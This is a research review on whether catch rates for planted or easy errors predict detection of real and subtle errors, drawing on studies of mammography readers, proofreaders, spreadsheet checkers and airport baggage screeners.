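Few radiologists see enough cancers in the clinic for anyone to measure their catch rate precisely. In the comparison with the first four sets, the radiologists had read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer over three years, and some had read only ten. A radiologist whose true catch rate is 87%, the study average, will typically score about 7 percentage points above or below that on 26 cancers by chance. On a test with 36 cases to recall and an average catch rate of 69%, chance typically shifts a score by about 8 points.

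Suppose radiologists' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 7 points both on the test and in the clinic. Only about half of the variation in each set of scores would then reflect real differences between radiologists, so the observed correlation would be only about 0.5 even if the same skill completely determined both true catch rates. The observed 0.46 would mean that the test and the clinic measure nearly the same skill. The overall figure of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.3, which is still weak.

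These corrected figures depend on an assumed spread, so the strength of the relationship remains uncertain. An organisation comparing its reviewers' audit scores with their records on natural errors would have the same problem, and would probably have far fewer than 26 known errors per reviewer.

### Other comparisons of test scores and clinical results

Earlier studies disagree about which test scores predict performance in the clinic. Miglioretti and colleagues describe one by Rutter and Taplin, who tested 27 US radiologists on 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Specificity on the test correlated with specificity in the clinic at 0.41, but sensitivity showed no clear relationship. Miglioretti and colleagues print the sensitivity correlation as −0.18, but their interval of −0.27 to 0.59 suggests the minus sign is a mistake. The specificity result could reflect a stable threshold for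 recall rather than skill, because radiologists who rarely recall healthy women on a test may need stronger evidence before they recall anyone.

In *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well with clinical audit*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2015) found the reverse with 20 radiologists. Each radiologist marked where the cancer was, and the catch rate on this test correlated with clinical sensitivity at 0.57. Specificity on the test didn't correlate significantly with any clinical measure. A third of the 60 mammograms had cancer, a higher share than in any of Miglioretti and colleagues' sets, so a test can apparently predict clinical results even when cancers are common.

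Soh and colleagues also compared radiologists' test results with the number of small invasive cancers each found in the clinic per mammogram read. The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.54 for all cancers. Small tumours are often harder to see, so this is modest evidence that the test measured something relevant to harder cancers. But with only 20 radiologists, a correlation has to be about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so any significant result will look fairly strong.

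Larger samples come from Britain, where people who read mammograms for the National Health Service regularly take PERFORMS, a test of challenging cases. *The relationship between real life breast screening and an annual self assessment scheme* (Scott, Evans and colleagues, 2009) compared test and clinical results for about 40 readers in one region. It found positive correlations, which Miglioretti and colleagues put at 0.29 to 0.41, but its measure of correct recalls showed no significant relationship.

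*The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) covered 536 readers in England. The number of cancers each reader missed on PERFORMS had a correlation of 0.23 with the rate at which they missed cancers in the clinic. With so many readers, this relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if we used PERFORMS to guess which of two readers had the better clinical record, we would be right about 57% of the time.

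This study also leaves out cancers that both readers overlooked. Two people read every mammogram in the English programme, and the researchers counted a cancer as missed only if the first reader overlooked it and the second caught it. The excluded cancers are likely to be the hardest ones, like the errors that every reviewer misses in capture-recapture. The correlation is therefore better evidence about moderately difficult cancers than about very subtle ones.

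### Do people who fail the test do worse in the clinic?

The British data provide some support for the failure inference. PERFORMS flags readers who score far below the rest. Between 2013 and 2016, 56 flagged readers found an average of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the clinic, while 396 other readers found 7.9. The two groups recalled about the same share of women, so the flagged readers didn't find fewer cancers simply because they were more reluctant to recall women.

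But the groups overlapped a lot. Within each group, the detection rate had a standard deviation of about 1.5 cancers per 1,000 women. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the flagged reader would have the better clinical record about 37% of the time. Some of this overlap is luck, because each reader sees few cancers. Still, a manager who retrained everyone the test flagged would retrain many people with good clinical records.

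Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, sorted 447 readers by how many cancers they found in the clinic and how many women they recalled. Readers who were weak on both measures scored significantly lower on the PERFORMS test, on average, than readers who found many cancers. This average difference doesn't show how many of the weak readers would pass the test.

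None of this directly tests whether failing on obvious cancers predicts failing on subtle ones, because PERFORMS uses challenging cases. A test with only obvious cancers would probably flag fewer people, and they might include some who were careless that day as well as some who couldn't read mammograms.

### Scores on obvious and subtle lesions

Radiology researchers often report separate scores for obvious and subtle abnormalities. For example, in *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* (2014), seven people looked for signs of a fungal lung infection on chest X-rays. The study measured how often a reader would rate an X-ray with the infection as more suspicious than one without it. Guessing would score 50%. The readers then used software that removes the ribs from the image, making the lungs easier to see.

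| Visibility of the infection | Ordinary X-ray | With the ribs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Very subtle | 58% | 66% |
| Subtle | 81% | 86% |
| Moderately subtle | 95% | 97% |
| Obvious | 99.5% | 99.2% |

On ordinary X-rays, readers were almost perfect at recognising obvious cases but did little better than guess on very subtle ones. We therefore can't estimate readers' scores on very subtle cases from their scores on obvious ones unless somebody has measured the gap. Performance on very subtle cases can also change without affecting performance on obvious ones. The software helped readers find very subtle infections, but a hospital that tested them only on obvious infections would have concluded that it was useless. Presumably, if the hospital then took the software away, readers would get worse at finding very subtle infections, and a test with obvious ones wouldn't detect the decline.

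These figures are averages across readers, so they don't show whether the person who did best on the obvious cases also did best on the subtle ones. Researchers could check this if they published each reader's score at each grade, but they would need many more than seven readers, and obvious cases on which readers' scores differed.

### Screening and diagnosis as separate skills

*Radiologists' interpretive skills in screening vs. diagnostic mammography* (Elmore, Cook and colleagues, 2016) gives a better idea of how closely skills can be related. It covers more than two million screening mammograms and almost 200,000 diagnostic ones, read by 468 US radiologists in ordinary practice. A screening mammogram is a routine check of a woman with no symptoms. A diagnostic mammogram investigates a particular concern, such as a lump, so the radiologist has some idea of where to look and often has additional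 images. Screening therefore depends more on searching, while diagnosis depends more on judging something already noticed.

Radiologists' catch rates on the two tasks correlated at 0.51, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.80. The statistical model behind this estimate accounts for differences between patients and for the small number of cancers some radiologists saw. Without the model, the correlations were only 0.31 for radiologists who had answered a survey about their background and 0.15 for the rest, so raw scores can substantially understate a relationship between skills.

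Elmore and colleagues call the relationship between the two skills moderate and suggest training radiologists differently for the two tasks. They describe an earlier study in which Beam and others found a similar imbalance on a test set and named it "expertise disequilibrium".

Screening and diagnosis involve the same organ, the same disease and similar images. If skill at one only moderately predicts skill at the other, it would be surprising if skill at noticing swapped labels predicted skill at noticing badly controlled experiments much better. The comparison isn't exact, because screening and diagnosis differ more in kind than in difficulty, but many easy and hard errors in research also differ in kind.

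### The laboratory effect

Radiologists may read the same mammogram differently when they know that no patient depends on the result, which researchers call the laboratory effect. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and his co-authors asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't seen. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic. Their results also differed less from one another there, so a radiologist who does much worse than her colleagues on a test might be only slightly worse at work.

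In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten Australian readers each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work. They tended to catch more cancers on the test than they had in the clinic, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the researchers chose each set to include ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten that she had missed, which fixed her clinical catch rate at about 50%. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, so she would catch a few of them on any second attempt. When five other readers read one of these sets, they typically caught 70% of the cancers.

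More usefully, this study measured how consistent the readers were. On a scale from 0 to 1, their test decisions agreed with their original decisions at 0.72 or 0.73 when they could see the woman's earlier mammograms. The five other readers, who read the same set twice under identical conditions, agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so much of the difference between test and clinic may be ordinary inconsistency. Agreement with the original decisions was lowest, at 0.69, when the researchers withheld the earlier mammograms, so a test should give people the information they normally have.

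### Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare

An audit can also change people's performance by making errors more common than usual. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't. Over nine months, they added these to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital, so slowly that only about 1% of the mammograms in the workload had cancer. Each added mammogram went to one radiologist, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one as a test. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in an experiment, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

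Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the experiment, so those seven were easy to detect. A high catch rate on easy errors when people know they are being tested may therefore not predict the catch rate on the same errors in daily work, let alone on harder ones.

Evans and colleagues explain that people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one and stop searching sooner. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the experiment, which fits a higher threshold in the clinic, although the difference wasn't significant. Under signal detection theory, the change in threshold implied by these rates would, on its own, raise the share of missed cancers from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the increase, to 30% in the clinic, would have to come from something else, such as less thorough searching. This estimate is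 rough because the clinical false alarm rate comes from only 50 mammograms.

The clinic and the experiment differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole difference in results. The researchers couldn't avoid this, because a clinic in which half the women had cancer would make everyone suspicious, and an experiment in which only 1% of the mammograms showed cancer would require radiologists to read thousands of healthy ones. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't be the reason, because radiologists should have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

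An auditor of research could reduce the problem by planting errors rarely and without warning, as airports do with baggage screeners. But this makes the audit slow. At one planted error per 100 reports, an organisation that reviews 500 reports a year would get only five results a year.

### When one finding hides another

Radiologists sometimes miss a second abnormality because they have already found one, an effect called satisfaction of search. They may feel satisfied and stop looking, as the name suggests, or keep looking but pay less attention. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues tested this by adding artificial nodules (small lumps) to chest X-rays that contained natural abnormalities. Radiologists were worse at detecting the natural abnormalities when the artificial nodules were there.

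This is a serious problem for anyone who plants errors in live work. If an auditor swaps two labels in a report, a reviewer might notice them, write a comment and pass over the missing control on the next page. The auditor would record a success even though the planted error had caused the reviewer to miss a natural one. An auditor could check for this by comparing how many natural errors reviewers find in reports with and without a planted one. Miglioretti and colleagues couldn't have detected the effect, because they asked radiologists to record only the most significant finding on each mammogram.

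People can also miss something obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Trafton Drew and his colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, many times larger than a typical nodule, to the last scan, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report it. Eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

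A gorilla in a lung scan is easy to spot for anyone who isn't searching for nodules. So an error that takes no special skill to recognise can still be hard to find if the reviewer's task focuses her attention on something else. If auditors always plant swapped labels and wrong totals, reviewers might learn to look for those and become more likely to miss other errors.

### AI readers and subtle lesions

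AI software also finds obvious abnormalities more often than subtle ones. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation of pulmonary abnormalities on chest radiographs* (2022) tested software on 65 abnormalities. The software found 42 of the 45 distinct ones (93%) but only 10 of the 20 obscure ones (50%). That is a gap of about 2.6 in log-odds, close to the gap of 3 in the earlier examples. But at least one human reader found 12 of the 13 abnormalities that the software missed, so what was hard for the software wasn't necessarily hard for people.

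More recent systems do better than human readers overall. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), three AI models found between 62.5% and 77.3% of 1,847 lesions on chest X-rays, while the doctors who first read the X-rays found 59.3%. The researchers graded 43% of the lesions as subtle or very subtle. To reach 77.3%, the best model must have found at least 47% of these, even if it found all the others. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 5% for the doctors, though they may have found many more. We can't tell from overall detection rates whether the models' advantage came from subtle lesions or from obvious ones that tired doctors overlooked.

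Researchers have also begun giving AI systems tests designed for people. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) tested an AI system on 600 cases from ten PERFORMS tests that British readers had taken between 2012 and 2023. This allows a fair comparison between the system and the readers on those cases. But the evidence linking PERFORMS scores to clinical performance comes from people, and even for them the link is weak. Researchers would have to measure it separately for AI systems, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern.

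## Do proofreaders who catch misspellings also catch errors of meaning?

Proofreading is a good way to test whether skill at catching easy errors carries over to hard errors of a different kind. Researchers can give the same reader a page containing both a misspelling that a ten-year-old would notice and a false claim that only a specialist would question. A radiologist reading mammograms, by contrast, is always looking for cancer, whether obvious or subtle.

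### Four ways to get a sentence wrong

Suppose a report contains the sentence "In March, the team collected water from the Nile in Egypt." An auditor could alter it in four ways:

| Alteration | Type of error | What a reader uses to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| "teh Nile" | Letters that don't form a word | Recognition of spellings |
| "form the Nile" | A real word in the wrong place | The sense of the sentence |
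| "In May", when an earlier page gives March | A contradiction within the text | Memory of the rest of the text |
| "in Peru" | A false statement about the world | Knowledge of geography |

A reader can catch "teh" without understanding the sentence, and so can a spell checker. But Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, point out that a spell checker is useless when a typing error produces another real word, such as "them" for "then". If a sentence says "May" where an earlier page gave a different month, the sentence is faultless on its own, so nobody can catch the error without remembering or checking the earlier page. A sentence that puts the Nile in Peru is easy to catch only because most people know roughly where the Nile is. A wrong boiling point for an obscure solvent would be the same type of error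 but much harder to catch.

### How many errors of each type do readers catch?

Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, tested 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 aged 64 to 79. Each read passages of about 350 words containing eight errors of spelling, eight of grammar and eight of meaning. The meaning errors included replacing "sun" with "moon" and swapping "smokers" with "nonsmokers". Readers found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. The passages had an error about every 15 words, which gave readers more reason to stay alert than an ordinary report would.

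In half of the passages, Shafto printed the errors in bold italics. Readers corrected 83% of the errors in those passages, compared with 59% in the others. The correction rate rose most for meaning errors, by 37 percentage points to about 76%, so most readers who missed a meaning error probably knew enough to correct it but hadn't noticed it.

The gap is smaller when readers know which type of error to expect. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people checked single sentences, a third of which contained an error. Readers looking for non-words, such as "trcak" for "track", caught 89% of them, while readers looking for wrong real words, such as "trial" for "trail", caught 81%. Readers looking for wrong real words also raised slightly more false alarms (3% to 4%, compared with 2%), so a reluctance to flag errors doesn't explain their lower catch rate.

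Misspellings also vary in difficulty. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the catch rate at 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for more complex ones.

Some natural errors are hard to notice because they are common. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, asked 211 Danish high school students to underline errors while reading for comprehension. The students tended to overlook the grammar errors that people their age often make and to notice the rarer ones. This may be partly because some of the common errors sound like the correct form. An unusual error invented by an auditor may therefore be easier to find than the errors her colleagues actually make.

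### Do the same people catch both?

To tell whether proofreaders who catch more misspellings also catch more errors of meaning, we need the correlation between the two scores across proofreaders, which proofreading researchers rarely publish. Averages aren't enough, as with the X-ray readers' scores on obvious and subtle infections.

Shafto doesn't publish it either, but we can calculate it from her results. She compared each reader's score on one type of error with the same reader's score on another. The result of that comparison depends on how much the difference between the two scores varied from reader to reader. If good spellers were also good at meaning, the difference would be similar for everyone. The correlation is

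r = (s₁² + s₂² − d²) / (2 × s₁ × s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two scores and d is the standard deviation of the difference between them. For spelling and meaning, s₁ is 0.18 and s₂ is 0.26. The test statistic of 8.66 for 47 readers implies that d is 0.37 × √47 / 8.66, or 0.293. The same method works for the other pairs:

| Types of error | Correlation across readers |
|---|---|
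| Spelling and grammar | 0.46 |
| Grammar and meaning | 0.38 |
| Spelling and meaning | 0.15 |

The correlation between readers' scores on misspellings and on errors of meaning is weak, and with so few readers its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.42. Rounding in the published figures could also move the estimate by almost 0.1 in either direction. The estimate is probably too low, because each score comes from only 16 errors and the sample mixes two age groups with different strengths. Correcting roughly for both problems raises it to about 0.35. Using spelling scores to guess which of two readers was better at catching errors of meaning would give the right answer between 55% and 61% of the time.

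Grammar scores are more closely related to spelling and meaning scores than those are to each other. This may be because grammar errors fall between the other two types, as catching them requires a reader to connect several words but seldom to think about what a passage claims. If so, an auditor who can't plant the type of error she cares about should plant the nearest type she can, although one small experiment is weak evidence for this.

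The two age groups provide more direct evidence against relying on spelling scores. Older readers did as well as younger ones on spelling but significantly worse on grammar and meaning. Shafto's statistics imply that the younger readers corrected about 23 percentage points more of the meaning errors. But the younger readers may have had an unfair advantage, since many were probably Oxford students and the harder passages came from psychology textbooks.

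Shafto describes a similar result from a 1993 experiment by Zabrucky and others. Older readers were as good as younger ones at noticing surface errors and false statements, but worse at noticing contradictions, especially when the conflicting sentences were far apart.

Some abilities and attitudes seem to help people catch errors in general. In Shafto's experiment, vocabulary correlated with overall accuracy at 0.46 after adjusting for age. Søby and colleagues found that students who did better on a grammar quiz caught more errors, and so did students who said language errors annoyed them. The annoyed students may have read more carefully or been more willing to underline things.

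### Noticing a contradiction and noticing a falsehood

Psychologists also plant errors to study comprehension monitoring, or how people notice that they have misunderstood a text or that the text doesn't make sense. Baker (1989), in *Metacognition, Comprehension Monitoring, and the Adult Reader*, reviews this research and asks how monitoring differs with reading ability, academic success and expertise. Researchers treat checking as several separate habits. A reader can check whether she understands each word, whether a statement agrees with what she already knows, and whether it agrees with the rest of the text.

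In an experiment with college students, those with a higher academic ranking were better at detecting false statements and problems with words, but the ranking was unrelated to how well they detected contradictions. So even a measure that should reflect far more than a spelling test does failed to predict how well students caught one important type of error.

The students also noticed falsehoods more often than contradictions when nobody had told them what to look for. They did better when the researchers told them to make all three checks, so some of the misses must have come from not making a check rather than from being unable to make it.

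Readers may also notice a problem and not report it. In another experiment, people read paragraphs and then tried to identify the confusing sections. They correctly identified only 38%, but their recall of the text and their comments about reading it showed that they had monitored their understanding better than that score suggests. Some readers may mentally replace a confusing statement with a sensible one. For example, a reviewer who reads "May" but remembers that the month should be March may carry on without being misled and leave the error in the report.

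People can know a fact and still miss a statement that contradicts it. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", even though they know Noah built the ark. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Moses fits the question well enough that people don't stop to check the name. Umanath, Dolan and Marsh reported in 2014 that older adults miss the error but give the right name when asked directly. Reviewers could therefore answer every question about an experiment correctly and still miss a false statement about it in a report.

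Shafto warns against treating a low catch rate as proof of poor understanding, because older adults generally understand text well and looking for errors may take attention that ordinary reading doesn't.

### Does looking for typos distract readers from meaning?

If looking for misspellings takes attention away from meaning, a high score could be a bad sign, because the reader may have paid less attention to the argument. A low score could come from a reader absorbed in the argument, so it would be unsafe to infer that this reader would also miss errors of meaning.

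Some indirect evidence suggests a trade-off between catching misspellings and catching errors of meaning. *Levels of Processing*, a paper on reading strategies, argues that proofreaders have to ignore grammar and meaning because these can lead them to overlook typographical errors. In its experiment, adults recalled more of a text when their task made them think more about its meaning. A reader who looks only at spelling will therefore probably remember less, and so be less likely to notice when one page contradicts an earlier one. But the researchers didn't test whether readers missed contradictions.

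Eye-tracking experiments also suggest that people read differently when they look for misspellings. Finnish readers normally spent 81 milliseconds longer on rare long words than on common ones, but 141 milliseconds longer when they were looking for misspellings. This suggests that they were examining the form of each word more closely. Other researchers have found that people catch errors more reliably in words that are hard to predict from context. Someone who follows the argument closely can predict more of the words, so she might be more likely to miss a typo.

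But readers don't always have to choose between types of error. The college students who learned about all three checks improved without any reported loss on one type of problem. In Shafto's experiment, people who caught more misspellings were, if anything, slightly better at catching errors of meaning. This result doesn't rule out a trade-off, since Shafto asked everyone to look for every type of error.

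A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant the same contradictions in every copy of a report, ask some readers to look only for typos and others to look for any error, and compare how many contradictions each group noticed. The result would matter most to an auditor whose reviewers knew that their scores depended on typos, because those reviewers would have a reason to look only for typos.

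### Noise and familiarity

Other conditions can change how often proofreaders catch errors of meaning without changing how often they catch misspellings. Shafto reports that background noise makes people worse at catching errors that depend on several words, but has no effect on catching errors within a single word. Moving reviewers to a noisy office might therefore make them miss more errors of meaning but leave their scores on a misspelling test unchanged.

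Familiarity with a text seems to help proofreaders catch both misspellings and errors of meaning. Levy and Begin found in *Proofreading familiar text* (1984) that people caught misspellings faster and more accurately in passages they had read before. Shafto reports that familiarity also helps with errors that depend on context.

Too much familiarity with a text can make people worse at proofreading it, however. In an experiment with student essays, people were better at proofreading somebody else's essay if they had first read a correct version, but they were worse at proofreading an essay they had written 20 minutes earlier. The errors included real words in the wrong place, such as "student like" for "student life". After a second experiment with a two-week delay, the researchers concluded that the likely cause was extreme familiarity rather than authorship itself. So if reviewers catch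 errors planted in reports that are new to them, an auditor can't assume they would do as well on their own team's work.

### Accountants who ignored misspellings

Spreadsheets are a clear case of failure inference going wrong. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 34 students and 13 professionals (mostly accountants) to correct them. They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which Howe and Simkin had 228 students check a very similar spreadsheet.

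| Group | Clerical errors, such as misspellings | Formula errors |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 17% | 79% |
| Students | 11% | 63% |
| Students in the earlier experiment | 66% | 54% |

Most of the professionals thought the clerical errors were irrelevant and showed little interest in them. In the earlier experiment, the instructions said the spreadsheet might contain clerical errors. A manager who chose a group by its clerical score would have picked the one that was worst at formulas. The earlier spreadsheet had ten clerical errors instead of four, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the difference between 17% and 66% is too large for that to explain.

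Within Bishop and McDaid's experiment, where everyone had the same instructions, the professionals did better than the students on both types of error. People's ranking on easy errors may therefore better predict their ranking on hard ones when everyone gives easy errors the same priority, though the professionals led by only six percentage points on clerical errors.

Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person looked at. The share of cells inspected correlated at about 0.8 with the number of errors corrected. The correlation is partly automatic, since correcting a cell counted as inspecting it, but people who look at more cells also have more chances to find every type of error. As with test suites that run more code, differences in thoroughness can make catch rates on easy and hard errors correlate even when the two types require different skills.

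One planted error went against the general pattern. A formula gave a warning above 7,000 instead of 70,000, and 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals may have understood the formula's logic so easily that they didn't examine the number. With only 13 professionals, the difference could also be due to chance.

### Natural errors in spreadsheets

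Errors planted in spreadsheets aren't always easy to find. Panko reports an average catch rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 experienced users looked for 15 planted errors. Their catch rates ranged from 2% to 58%. Anderson also ran 11 automated tools on the same errors, and the correlation between the people's catch rates and the tools' was almost zero. For example, the tools caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, compared with 15% for people.

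Instead of planting errors, Aurigemma and Panko used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 mistakes that students had made while building them. Other students, each checking one spreadsheet, found 56% of the mistakes, which is within the range for planted errors. They found 69% of the execution errors, where the intended formula was right but was entered wrongly, and 48% of the planning errors, where the intended formula was wrong. There were only 16 execution errors, so this difference could be due to chance.

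For automated tools, the origin of the errors seemed to matter much more. Aurigemma and Panko tested two tools on the students' mistakes, and the tools usefully flagged only 0.5%. In earlier tests on planted errors, various tools had scored between 27% and 84%. The tools weren't all the same across these tests, and Aurigemma and Panko didn't test features that map a spreadsheet's structure. But they point out that most of the planted errors were of types the tools were designed to find, while 84% of the natural ones were planning errors. Planning errors may leave no visible trace, because a formula can be consistent with its neighbours and still calculate the wrong thing.

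Powell, Baker and Lawson's results seem to contradict this. Of the errors they found in 50 business spreadsheets, automated tools caught about 80% and people caught only 18%. But these percentages exclude errors that nobody found, and the inspectors may have missed many planning errors because they spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and didn't talk to its author.

Having several people check a spreadsheet helps mainly with the harder errors. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that individuals catch 50% to 60% of errors and teams up to 80%, and that almost all of the gain comes from the types of error individuals find hardest. Bishop and McDaid estimated that groups of three students would correct 81% of errors if they pooled their results, up from 58% for one student. If every error were equally hard and the students missed errors independently, three students would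 correct 93%. The 81% estimate therefore suggests that some errors were hard for nearly everyone. An organisation that tested its reviewers only on errors that individuals almost always catch would see little benefit from adding a second or third.

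## What have airports and forensic laboratories learned from planting tests in live work?

Airport screeners and fingerprint examiners can encounter planted tests during ordinary work, and the results can affect their jobs, whereas people in proofreading experiments know they are being tested and little depends on their scores. US authorities have tested airport screeners since at least the 1970s, so airports also show what can go wrong when an institution relies on such tests for years.

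### How threat image projection works

Airport screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-rays of baggage, where real ones are very rare. Many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added one. If she doesn't react to an added image in time, the machine displays a message that she missed it. The software typically adds images to between 1% and 4% of bags, partly to keep screeners alert, because people often miss things they rarely see.

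*Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes three things that make an item hard to recognise: an unusual viewing angle, other objects overlapping it, and a cluttered bag. These affect experienced screeners as well as novices, and screeners vary a lot in how well they cope with them. In cabin baggage screening, the software inserts an image of the item at a random position in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The same knife might appear among shirts or behind a laptop, so the difficulty of each test depends partly on chance.

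*Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) describes a separate test of 256 images that deliberately varies all three factors. CASRA (2012), which developed the test, reports that screeners who scored higher on it also caught more projected images at work. This suggests that the ability to handle difficult views contributes to a screener's everyday score.

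### How many images does a reliable score need?

Hofer and Schwaninger compared each screener's catch rates on odd- and even-numbered days. If the catch rate measures a stable skill, the two rates should be similar.

| | Cabin baggage | Hold baggage |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Difficulty of images | Easy, with catch rates near the ceiling | Harder, with a wider spread of catch rates |
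| Correlation after one month | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation over the whole study | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

Seven months of easy images distinguished between screeners less well than one month of harder ones. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because each bomb in the harder images, which showed hold baggage, stayed in the same place in the same bag, so luck affected the results less.

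Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In the first six months, a screener had to see 93 images for her score to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that chance accounted for 30% of the variation in scores. In the last six months, she had to see 189. Average catch rates had risen, leaving less room for screeners to differ.

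Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last six months, about four in five screeners had seen too few images to reach that level. A research organisation that plants 50 flaws a year across all its reviewers would have far less information about each reviewer.

Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise in catch rates came from screeners getting better at finding weapons and how much came from seeing the same images repeatedly. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

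### Do the scores predict who finds real objects?

In a covert test, someone tries to carry a real prohibited item or a simulated bomb through security. The item is still planted, but it is physically in the bag, so the test is closer to the real task than projected images are. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests with the same screeners' scores on projected images, averaged over the six months before and after each test.

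Screeners who caught more projected images also caught more covert items. The average covert catch rate was 79%. According to the researchers' model, a screener one standard deviation above average on projected images would catch about 85% of covert items, and a screener one below would catch about 72%. This is good evidence that catch rates on projected images predict how screeners rank on covert tests, at least when comparing groups of screeners. But Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mitroff and others that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

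Projected images did worse at predicting what share of threats screeners would catch. Catch rates were higher on projected images than in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected images shouldn't be expected to catch 90% of real threats.

The airport also graded its covert tests by difficulty. For a gun at one of the checkpoints, the model implies these catch rates:

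| Score on projected images | Easiest covert tests | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 87% | 69% | 44% |
| Average | 82% | 61% | 35% |
| One standard deviation below average | 76% | 51% | 27% |

Detection falls by about 2.1 in log-odds from the easiest tests to the hardest. This drop may be somewhat exaggerated, because the airport's staff reviewed each test's difficulty afterward and might have judged an item harder if the screener had missed it.

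The table can't show whether projected images predict performance on the hardest tests as well as on the easiest, because the model assumes, as the Rasch model does, that a better score raises the log-odds of a catch by the same amount at every level of difficulty. The researchers could check this by estimating the relationship separately for each level, though they might have too few hard tests to get a clear answer.

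Some of the relationship may also arise because some screeners are more willing than others to flag a bag. Buser and colleagues had no usable false alarm rates to check this, but among Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners, the share of bags without a planted threat that each person flagged ranged from 0% to 19%.

### What have covert tests found?

*Aviation Security* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), states that airport screeners missed 13% of test objects in 1978 and about 20% in 1987. These tests used standard objects, such as guns, that were fairly easy to spot. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw screening at the time, also ran harder tests with realistic simulated bombs. It could fine an airline up to $11,000 when screeners missed a standard object, but it treated the bomb tests as training and imposed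 no fines for misses. Airlines therefore had a financial reason to prepare screeners for the easy test.

The FAA stopped publishing results in 1997, but GAO's auditors found a serious mistake in how it measured progress. It combined the results for standard objects and bombs into one catch rate, which rose between 1998 and 1999, although screeners had become worse at finding both. The FAA had simply run a larger share of easy tests. These invented numbers show how this can happen:

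| | Easy objects caught | Hard objects caught | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Second year | 120 of 160 (75%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 134 of 200 (67%) |

A change in the mix of test objects could change the detection rate without anyone cheating. FAA officials said that the agents running the tests chose which objects to use, and that security officials hadn't known the mix would change. GAO recommended separate goals for the two kinds of object. The FAA declined, partly because the Department of Transportation wanted to limit its number of goals.

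The most famous result became public through a leak in June 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. If that is right, the true catch rate on such attempts was probably between 1% and 12%. This doesn't show that screeners had become far worse since 1987, because the testers and their methods were different. The result also depended on more than the screeners' eyesight. At a U.S. House hearing later that year, a member quoted the department's inspector general as saying that failures in further tests that September involved technology and procedures as well as human error.

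### When screeners recognise the test

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has its staff at each airport run covert tests on screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) reports that when the TSA hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse, and the TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably been too high. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said it was difficult to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

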